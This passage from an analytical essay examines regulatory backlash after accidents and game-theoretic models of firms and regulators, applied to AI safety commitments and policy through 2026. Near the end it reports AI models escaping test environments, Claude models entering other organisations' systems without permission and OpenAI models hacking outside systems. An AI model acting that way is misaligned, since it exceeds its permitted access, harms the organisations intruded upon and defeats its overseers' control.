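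The example leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the firm's own property, which also give the firm reason to be careful. It also assumes that firms know the risks. Trout points out that even well-meaning firms can cause an industry-wide disaster, because the more firms there are, the more likely it is that one will mistake a dangerous product for a safe one.

### The United States after Three Mile Island

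On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and its core partly melted. The roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Studies found negligible effects on health.

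The commission (NRC) nevertheless changed its rules for every nuclear plant in the country. It required better equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and it stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. Benson notes that it also stopped licensing reactors until February 1980. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) says that Congress and the NRC's leaders wanted to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, and that the reforms frustrated plant owners.

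At least part of this response rested on a reasonable inference about the industry. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The reactor was at low power, and the operators found the problem in time. Nobody clearly passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. A targeted response to the near miss might have prevented the accident, but the failure had done no visible harm, so there was little pressure to act. The NRC credits its later reforms with significantly improving safety, though it is judging its own work.

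The accident's effect on the growth of nuclear power is harder to isolate, because the industry was already in trouble. Benson found that regulation began to tighten around 1970. In 1971 a court ruled that the government had to prepare its own environmental impact statements for new reactors. Construction permits issued before the ruling took an average of 14 months to review, applications under review at the time took 40, and later ones took 33. Review times had begun to rise before the ruling, so the ruling can't account for the whole increase.

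Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then slowed to about 3%, which left utilities with more power stations than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20% soon after the accident, a heavy burden on projects that borrow for years before they earn anything. Construction costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

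Poberejsky and Gex attribute a far larger effect to the accident. They compared the United States with a weighted combination of other countries chosen to match its earlier record of reactor building, and estimated that without the accident it would have about 200 more reactors today. They also note that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

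Those cancellations are good evidence that something changed after 1979, but interest rates and surplus capacity also peaked in those years. The estimate of 200 reactors is less convincing because the method attributes to the accident whatever set the United States apart after 1979, including the effects of a 1978 law that opened the electricity market to independent producers. The accident probably hastened the cancellation of many half-built reactors, but orders for new ones had already almost stopped.

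When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that the owners of other plants pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. Fear of a backlash against the whole industry can thus lead firms to suppress information that would help a government tell careful firms from careless ones. However, the industry also set up a body to police itself.

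The effects of a backlash vary between countries. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) found that opposition to nuclear power was widespread in both France and the United States but affected their programmes differently, which it attributed to their different political institutions. Opponents in the United States had many ways to intervene, including licensing hearings, the courts and state governments.

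### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami overwhelmed the 5.7-metre sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Another company's plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced waves of similar height, yet people took refuge there. Poberejsky and Gex note that Onagawa stood on higher ground, with defences reaching 14.7 metres, and shut down safely.

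Japan, which had 54 reactors at the time of the accident, nevertheless shut them all down, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* describes the shutdown as a suspension so that owners could take safety measures. The government never banned nuclear power, but a new regulator set stricter requirements in 2013. The first two reactors to restart under them did so in August and October 2015, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Despite its better defences, Onagawa did not restart a reactor until late 2024. By April 2026 Japan had restarted 15 reactors, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

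The effect of an accident is clearer in Japan than in the United States because all of Japan's reactors stopped soon after Fukushima. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated how many people died because the shutdown raised electricity prices. They put the accident's own toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Extrapolated to the whole country, the deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that toll within four years.

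That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was over-regulation, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents, not the one that had already happened. If four years of higher prices kill as many people as an accident like Fukushima, the shutdown saves lives only if it prevents more than one such accident every four years. Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. The risk may have looked higher after Fukushima, and a count of deaths omits lost homes and contaminated land. Even so, these figures suggest that keeping every reactor closed for years led to more deaths than it prevented. They aren't evidence against the stricter safety requirements themselves, which regulators could have imposed while letting plants that already met them reopen sooner.

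The politics changed once the cost of the restrictions became more visible. The American Nuclear Society reports that in March 2026, as the conflict in Iran pushed up energy bills, the leader of a Japanese opposition party called for full use of nuclear power. The prime minister also supported it.

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, quote a nuclear industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere." Germany reacted to Fukushima although none of its own reactors had failed. Poberejsky and Gex recount that the government halted planned extensions of reactor licences within three days, and three months later committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Investigators had not yet established the accident's causes and consequences. An earlier German government had already planned a phase-out, so the accident revived and accelerated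 an existing policy.

### When the restrictions fall on one firm

Regulators responded very differently to a robotaxi accident in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

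Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in San Francisco. In March 2024 another state regulator allowed it to expand into Los Angeles. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, though the accident was not the only reason. The company had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

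California could single out Cruise because it licensed each company separately and had evidence specific to Cruise. The company's behaviour after the accident also made this easier, since it later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. The case shows that a government can confine a sanction to one firm, but it is weak evidence that a government would do so after a disaster with many deaths and no sign of a cover-up.

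Aviation provides some evidence about deadlier accidents. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered changes to the flight manual but let the model keep flying. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the total to 346 deaths. Regulators around the world then grounded that model but not other airliners, and the US agency cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software involved in the crashes. The first response was too weak and the second was severe, but neither restricted the whole industry.

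The way governments investigate accidents may help explain this difference from nuclear power. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause and the Federal Aviation Administration writes any new rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses this arrangement as one of several models for AI. When investigators identify a fault in one aircraft, officials have something specific to fix, and grounding every airliner would disrupt travel in ways voters would notice immediately. Shared reputation can't explain the difference, because, as Trout notes, demand for air travel also drops after fatal crashes.

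Even in Japan, a recent nuclear scandal has not led to another general shutdown. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake-safety data for its Hamaoka plant. The company's president and chairman announced their resignations in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that the scandal revived public distrust of nuclear power in general. But other companies' reactors kept running, and that January TEPCO restarted a reactor for the first time since the Fukushima accident.

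## The repeated game between a firm and its regulator

A firm usually deals with the same regulator for many years, and each side's behaviour depends partly on how it expects the other to act later. Scholz modelled this relationship as an "enforcement dilemma", a prisoner's dilemma between one firm and one agency, and worked out when repeated dealings make compliance worthwhile. A small extension of his example shows how the prospect of an indiscriminate crackdown can make firms careless before any accident happens.

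### One year of the enforcement dilemma

Each year the firm either complies with the purpose of a pollution rule or evades it, and the agency is either flexible or strict. A flexible agency overlooks trivial violations and lets the firm cut pollution by cheaper means than the rule prescribes. A strict agency enforces the rule exactly as written. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the firm's annual cost, followed by the annual cut in pollution, which is the agency's payoff.

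| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Two of the four outcomes come from pollution cases that Scholz investigated in California. In one district, the firm complied and the agency was flexible. They worked together on changes to the production process, which cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) would have, and at a much lower cost. In another district, the firm evaded and the agency was strict. The firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz gave only rough costs, "perhaps" $2 million for the first firm and "probably" more than $3 million for the second.

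The other two outcomes are hypothetical. A firm that misled a flexible agency might spend only $1 million and cut pollution by 50 tons. A firm that changed its process and then had to install the scrubber anyway might pay $1.5 million for the changes and $2.5 million for the scrubber.

With these numbers, complying costs the firm $1 million more than evading, whatever the agency does. The agency gets 25 more tons of cuts by being strict, whether the firm complies or evades. So if they deal with each other only once, the firm evades and the agency is strict, which is the only Nash equilibrium. The firm pays $3 million and cuts 75 tons. If both had cooperated, it would have paid $2 million and cut 100 tons.

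Both sides in the cooperative California case worried about being exploited. The firm had to develop its alternative without formal approval, and the agency had to consent without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

### Answering evasion with strictness

Scholz's solution is for the agency to play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, and each year after that it is strict with the firms that evaded the year before and flexible with the rest. A strict agency costs the firm $2 million more than a flexible one, so complying costs an extra $1 million this year and saves $2 million next year. With a discount factor of δ, compliance pays when

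2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ ½.

The firm faces the same comparison every year, whatever it did before, so no mixture of compliance and evasion does better. Scholz expected most firms to pass the test. He cited estimates that the average industrial corporation's cost of capital was 18 to 20% a year, which implies a discount factor of about 0.8. At that value, constant compliance costs the firm $10 million in present value, evading once and then complying costs $10.6 million, and constant evasion costs $13 million.

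Scholz wanted enforcement to be "at once vengeful and forgiving". If the agency retaliates immediately, a persistent evader can exploit its flexibility only once. If the agency also forgives, an evader has a reason to stop. At a discount factor of 0.8, returning to compliance costs an evading firm $12 million, because it must comply for one year under a strict agency. Continuing to evade costs $15 million. If the agency blacklisted the firm permanently, complying would cost $20 million, so the firm would keep evading. Later proposals for responsive regulation, which escalates penalties when a firm fails to cooperate, follow similar reasoning.

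Scholz drew on computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which tit-for-tat did well against a wide range of strategies. Tit-for-tat is also easy to recognise, so firms can see how the agency will respond and learn that they gain nothing by testing it. This matters because many firms comply only conditionally. Chester Bowles suggested, from his experience with price controls during the Second World War, that about 20% of firms obey any rule, 5% always disobey, and the remaining 75% comply if the threat to punish the 5% is convincing.

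The difference in how the agency treats compliant and evasive firms matters more than the general level of penalties. In another of Scholz's examples, firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to comply. Adding the same $1,000 sanction to every outcome would not change that threshold. When he reduced the sanction by $150 for compliant firms and by $450 under flexible enforcement, the threshold fell to 0.24. But if the agency gets better at finding faults in compliant firms and no better at catching evaders, the threshold can rise to 0.92. This could easily happen if a regulator learns most about the firms that volunteer information.

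### Adding a crackdown that ignores conduct

Scholz's discount factor includes the chance that there will be another round, but his formula leaves out the chance of a crackdown on every firm. To extend his example, suppose that at the end of each year the agency has a probability *q* of becoming permanently strict with every firm, whatever its record. After that, compliance no longer earns better treatment, so the firm evades and pays $3 million a year.

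Complying still costs an extra $1 million this year. But the firm saves $2 million next year only if there has been no crackdown in the meantime, so the saving is now worth 2δ(1 − *q*) today. Compliance pays when

δ(1 − *q*) ≥ ½.

The upper limit on *q* is about 17% at a discount factor of 0.6 and 37.5% at 0.8. At exactly 0.5, the firm would not tolerate any risk of a crackdown.

The severity of the crackdown doesn't appear in this condition because the firm would bear the cost whether it complied or not. The chance that its own care prevents a crackdown adds little incentive to comply here. With a discount factor of 0.8, a permanent crackdown costs a compliant firm at most $5 million in total. Lowering the probability of a crackdown by 3 percentage points, as in the earlier example of five firms, is therefore worth at most $120,000 a year, compared with the $1 million cost of complying.

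Expecting a crackdown can do harm even if the crackdown never happens. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 that puts the risk of a crackdown at 20% will evade now. The agency will respond with strictness, and cooperation will break down without an accident. Scholz likewise observed that firms cooperate less today when they expect changes that will make cooperation less rewarding.

Exempting compliant firms, even unreliably, restores some of the incentive to comply. If a compliant firm has a chance *x* of being exempt, its probability of being subject to a crackdown falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *x*). With a discount factor of 0.6 and a 30% risk of a crackdown, a firm would still comply if it had at least a 45% chance of being exempt.

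### From a polluting factory to an AI company

In an AI version of the game, a developer can comply by making the safety investment the regulator wants, even where nobody is checking, or evade by doing the least it can pass off as adequate. The regulator can be flexible and accept the developer's own methods of showing that a system is safe, or be strict and prescribe tests, paperwork and waiting periods for every developer.

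Cooperation could be especially valuable in AI. Scholz argued that flexibility helps most when situations are too complex for unambiguous rules, and that firms share more information about new problems when they expect the agency to help solve them. AI developers often discover risks that no existing rule covers. But the threshold of one-half comes from Scholz's example and may be very different for AI.

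Competition probably raises the threshold. In Scholz's table, evasion saves money but doesn't put the firm ahead of its rivals. Suppose evading a flexible agency also gives a developer a lead worth $0.5 million. The developer gains $1.5 million this year and loses $2 million next year, so it complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If the lead is worth $1 million, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, and the agency would have to stay strict for more than a year after each evasion to deter it.

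#### Few firms

Having few firms to regulate should help, because the regulator can get to know each of them. Scholz cited figures of 1,515 inspection sites per inspector at the US workplace safety agency, which was known for strictness, and 63 for California's dairy inspectors, who were known for cooperation. But a few firms can also organise more easily and jointly offer the agency less compliance than it could get from each of them separately. Scholz thought this most likely when an isolated agency regulates a single industry.

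The agency may also exploit the firms. Scholz imagined an agency that oversees 100 firms and has $100 to spend on enforcement at each, though a compliant firm requires only $80 of enforcement. As more firms comply, the agency uses the savings to enforce more strictly against all of them. Once every firm complies, each faces the full $100 of enforcement meant for evaders. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* describes a related problem, the ratchet effect, in which a firm that reveals low costs gives the regulator a reason to tighten its requirements later. An AI developer that found a cheap way to test its systems thoroughly might therefore keep it secret.

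#### Unclear standards

Tit-for-tat depends on the agency's ability to tell compliance from evasion. Suppose the agency mistakes a compliant firm for an evader with probability *e* and misses an evader with probability *m*. Complying then improves the firm's chance of flexible treatment next year by only 1 − *e* − *m*, and the minimum discount factor becomes 1/[2(1 − *e* − *m*)]. If both error rates are 20%, the minimum is 0.83, which is too high for Scholz's average firm even with no risk of a crackdown. Errors that large would not be surprising in AI, where experts still disagree about what counts as adequate testing.

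#### Hidden conduct

Evasion may also go undetected for a long time. Scholz represented this by making each round of the game last as long as the agency takes to find out what the firm did. The table applies his method to a firm with an annual discount factor of 0.8 and adds the risk of an indiscriminate crackdown.

| Time needed to discover evasion | Discount factor over that time | Highest annual risk of a crackdown at which compliance pays |
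|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 11.6% |
| 3 years | 0.51 | 0.8% |

If evasion takes more than about three years to detect, the firm evades even when it is certain there will be no crackdown. Slow detection and an unpredictable government therefore worsen each other's effects, and a regulator that found evasion faster could offset some political risk.

The agency also needs a reason to keep inspecting. In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) point out that a regulator who trusts a firm has little reason to pay for inspections, and that a firm expecting no inspections has little reason to make an effort. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. To save money, US regulators had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation largely blamed the plane's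 two crashes on "grossly insufficient oversight".

In one model, a regulator that can't commit to inspections in advance can still get full effort and honest reports by inspecting on a predictable schedule. If it skips an inspection, the firm notices and stops making an effort, so the regulator has a reason to keep to the schedule. A firm that reports its own lapse pays a reduced penalty, and inspections stop until it reports that it is compliant again. Random inspections would be cheaper, but they require a regulator that can commit to them, because the firm couldn't tell whether they were being carried out. The result also depends on lapses lasting long enough for the next inspection to find them. An AI company's understaffed security team might still be understaffed at the next visit, but a test it skipped before a release might leave no trace.

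#### Changing governments

The agency has to be patient too. Being strict with a compliant firm gains Scholz's agency 25 tons this year, but loses it 50 tons next year if the firm responds by evading. The agency therefore stays flexible only if its discount factor is at least one-half. Suppose an official has a discount factor of 0.8, cares only about results achieved while in office, and has a 40% chance of losing the job within a year. This official values next year's results at only 0.48 times this year's, and so does better by cracking down.

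Political pressure can have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agency's future loss of 50 tons is worth 40 tons today. The agency then does better by being strict if this earns it credit with voters worth more than 15 tons. Scholz also described the reverse case, in which firms reward a lenient agency with political support. If that support is worth 26 tons or more, the agency is always flexible and the firms always evade, which he compared to an industry capturing its regulator.

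#### A harm that may end the game

Under tit-for-tat, a firm's first evasion always succeeds. In Scholz's example, the result is 50 extra tons of pollution for a year, but an AI catastrophe might leave no later round in which the regulator could respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing AI developers, accounts for this by weighting each firm's future profits by the probability of surviving to earn them.

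Scholz's table can't represent such a risk directly, because it contains only costs, and a firm that ceased to exist would seem to save money. Suppose instead that the firm earns $10 million a year before these costs, that its discount factor is 0.8, and that evading for a year adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that ends its business. If it complies, its profits from next year onwards are worth $32 million today. It therefore counts the added risk as a cost of $0.32 million, about a third of what it saves by evading. The firm ignores harm to everyone else in this calculation, and the agency can't penalize it after a catastrophe that ends its business. This is a good reason to check each of the most dangerous systems before release, however good the developer's record.

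### When the regulator moves first

So far the firm and the agency have chosen at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The leader predicts the follower's response to each option and picks the option with the best result for itself. Regulators are natural leaders because they can announce a policy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows how this applies to inspectors.

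Suppose Scholz's agency can bind itself before the firm chooses. If it promises to treat the firm the same way whatever the firm does, the firm evades. The agency then gets 50 tons if it promised to be flexible and 75 tons, the same as without a promise, if it promised to be strict. But if it commits to responding in the same year, flexibly if the firm complies and strictly if it evades, complying costs the firm $2 million and evading costs $3 million. The firm then complies even if it cares nothing about the future, and the agency gets 100 tons.

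Under this rule, the firm also still complies when the risk of a crackdown is higher. If the agency is strict with probability *q* whatever the firm does, complying costs the firm an average of 2 + 2*q* million dollars, so it complies as long as *q* is no more than 50%. However, the rule works only if the agency observes the firm's conduct before deciding how to treat it, and keeps its promise even though it could get 125 tons by being strict with a compliant firm.

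An agency that can't make its promise conditional may do better to wait until it sees how serious a violation is before deciding how much to investigate. Leshem and Tabbach compared this approach with fixing the level of investigation in advance in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (2012). Fixing the level deters violations directly but leads to excessive spending on enforcement. Waiting also deters some violations, because offenders expect a worse violation to attract more investigation. They found that waiting is better when sanctions are low, since even a firm commitment then deters little. They assumed that catching the offender undoes part of the harm, as when police recover stolen goods, so the case for waiting is weaker when the damage is irreversible.

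In several models of AI regulation, the regulator moves first. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator sets minimum safety levels before any developer invests. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators to the race model of Han and colleagues. In this version, governments license private regulators, which decide how much to invest in detecting unsafe development. AI companies see this decision before choosing how careful to be. If detection is good enough, companies that would otherwise be careless become careful.

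The way regulators are paid can undermine this result. If they are rewarded only for catching careless companies, they earn nothing from detection once it has made every company careful. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. The government then needs its own expertise to discover what they missed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) also treats regulators as players with their own interests. In that model, rewarding regulators for good work can support some trustworthy development if the systems are not too risky for their users.

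#### Whether governments can keep their promises

First-mover models usually assume that the regulator will carry out its announced policy. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, argued that firms have reason to doubt this, because a government cannot legally bind its own future actions. In 1975 the US Congress set fuel-economy standards for cars sold from 1978. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the following model years, and the government granted it. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so the firms could have met the standards only by restricting which models they sold.

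A firm can weaken a rule by not preparing for it. In Kleit's model, a firm certain that the president can and will step in makes no advance investment, while one certain that the president can't makes the full investment. Governments don't always give way. Carmakers won some delays but eventually installed pollution controls in the 1970s. But if AI companies had done little safety work by the time a law took effect, enforcing it might mean withdrawing products that millions of people use, and the government would be under pressure to postpone it.

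Governments can also break promises after firms have invested. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, modelled a regulator that sets a utility's prices after it has built a power plant. In their example, a price that covers the full cost of the plant gives consumers a benefit of 3,313, and the utility breaks even. Once the plant exists, the regulator can raise consumers' benefit to 4,050 by lowering the price, but the utility then loses 700. A utility that expects this doesn't build, and consumers get nothing. In practice, US regulators had by 1987 refused to let utilities recover an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion spent on nuclear plants.

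Safety investment can be vulnerable in the same way. Once an AI company has paid for it, the public has safer systems whether or not the government rewards the company, and officials may gain votes by restricting all AI companies. According to Blackman and Zeckhauser, regulators have historically kept their commitments to utilities mainly because they needed the utilities to keep investing. That reason might not apply to AI, because a government may want less AI development after a disaster.

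Legal guarantees can make repeated dealings more reliable. In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, Gilbert and Newbery (1994) modelled a long relationship between a utility and a regulator that is tempted to under-reward past investment. They found that efficient investment could be sustained under a wider range of conditions when the regulator was constitutionally committed to an adequate return on prudent investment. A comparable guarantee for AI might protect companies from some later restrictions if they could prove they had been careful. It would need an exception for accidents that revealed a danger in every company's systems, but a government determined to crack down could abuse that exception.

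## Whether AI companies and governments have followed the pattern

Between 2023 and December 2026, AI companies invested less in safety than they said the industry should, partly because of competition. The crackdown expected after a failure hasn't happened. Governments have mostly responded to AI risks with voluntary agreements, disclosure rules and investigations, and the US federal government has openly preferred self-policing to regulation.

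### How far companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, helping people identify AI-generated content, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

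The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, because 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing that counted toward the score. The other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and some companies that scored zero on model weights largely don't develop models. But the White House hadn't set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders couldn't tell a company that kept its work private from one that had done nothing.

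The results only partly fit a race to the bottom. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies competing hardest in AI. They were also among the first to sign, so they had more time and faced more scrutiny. The differences between commitments fit the pattern better. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Customers can see a watermark, but they rarely learn how well a company secures its weights unless the weights are stolen.

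At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further by promising to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

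Many of the published frameworks are too vague to hold a company to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria and gave low marks, though they say this may be natural in such a young field. They found it hard to predict from the frameworks what a company would do, or to tell later whether it had done what it promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) likewise says it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks, and names only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having promised to commission outside reviews. In the repeated game between firms, a vague promise has the same effect as a low chance of detection, because rivals can't respond to a breach that nobody can identify.

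### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

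Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

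The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. The difference between the two lists closely matches the problem in the race models, where companies forgo precautions they would take if their rivals did too.

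Anthropic's position resembles that of a player in an assurance game. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company will adopt the stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. But these statements can't prove that it is in an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make them.

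Anthropic's policy changed less in practice than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. It replaced its commitment to pause with promises of a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

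Critics were more concerned about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, but they view the revision fairly positively because they think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. A defence of the revision on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people should judge changes to such policies on their merits, since companies that fear criticism for every revision will be reluctant to fix what isn't working.

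The commitments had also changed in smaller ways before 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards. That same month, according to its record of changes, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. But even if the change was sensible, a standard that is loosened just as it starts to apply is a weak constraint.

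In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model. Dropping the promise is good evidence that competition weakened what a leading company was willing to promise, but poor evidence of how careful the company would be.

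### Money and testing time

Direct evidence on safety investment is scarce because companies seldom publish what they spend on it. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, after the team had broken up, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

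Testing time has also shrunk in at least one case. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since companies have automated much of the work, but they may miss dangers that take time to find.

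A more serious allegation followed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If this is accurate, the company knew of a risk and gave it too little weight, which is closer to the careless firm in models of underinvestment than to a team that ran out of time. The allegation doesn't show that competition was the cause.

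The financial incentives favour speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn a return on that investment, each leading developer has to stay ahead of its rivals and of cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

Companies have also done more than the law required. No US law required the third level of safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, which included software that screens conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies added similar filters for biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic began working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. It also met one of its public safety goals nearly three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, according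 to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), attributes some of this to a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone drawn by one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Safety practices could plausibly benefit a company this way, because skilled researchers are scarce. But Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, and the effect would be strongest for practices that job candidates can see.

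The evidence shows that companies have been less careful than they said the industry should be, and that competition is one reason. It doesn't show that safety investment has fallen overall. Companies had safeguards in 2026 that didn't exist in 2023, but their models had also become far more capable, and nobody has measured whether the safeguards kept pace.

### What governments did, and what came first

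If governments followed the pattern, they would impose restrictions soon after a failure. Most of the main measures don't fit that sequence.

| Measure | What it involves | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, with more for the most capable | A 2021 proposal, extended after the release of ChatGPT |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The governor's veto of a stricter bill in 2024 |
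| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | A debate similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The California and New York laws |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | Models reaching outside systems during tests |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2026 | Demands for documents and testimony | Safety incidents, among other concerns |

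Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York were responding mainly to rapid progress in AI and to warnings about future harm. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, came closer in time to that summer's incidents, but it resembles the earlier state laws, which suggests that lawmakers were building on them.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This proposal suggests that the Commission is not set on punishing the industry.

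The incidents of 2026 were a better test of how the US government responds to failure. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

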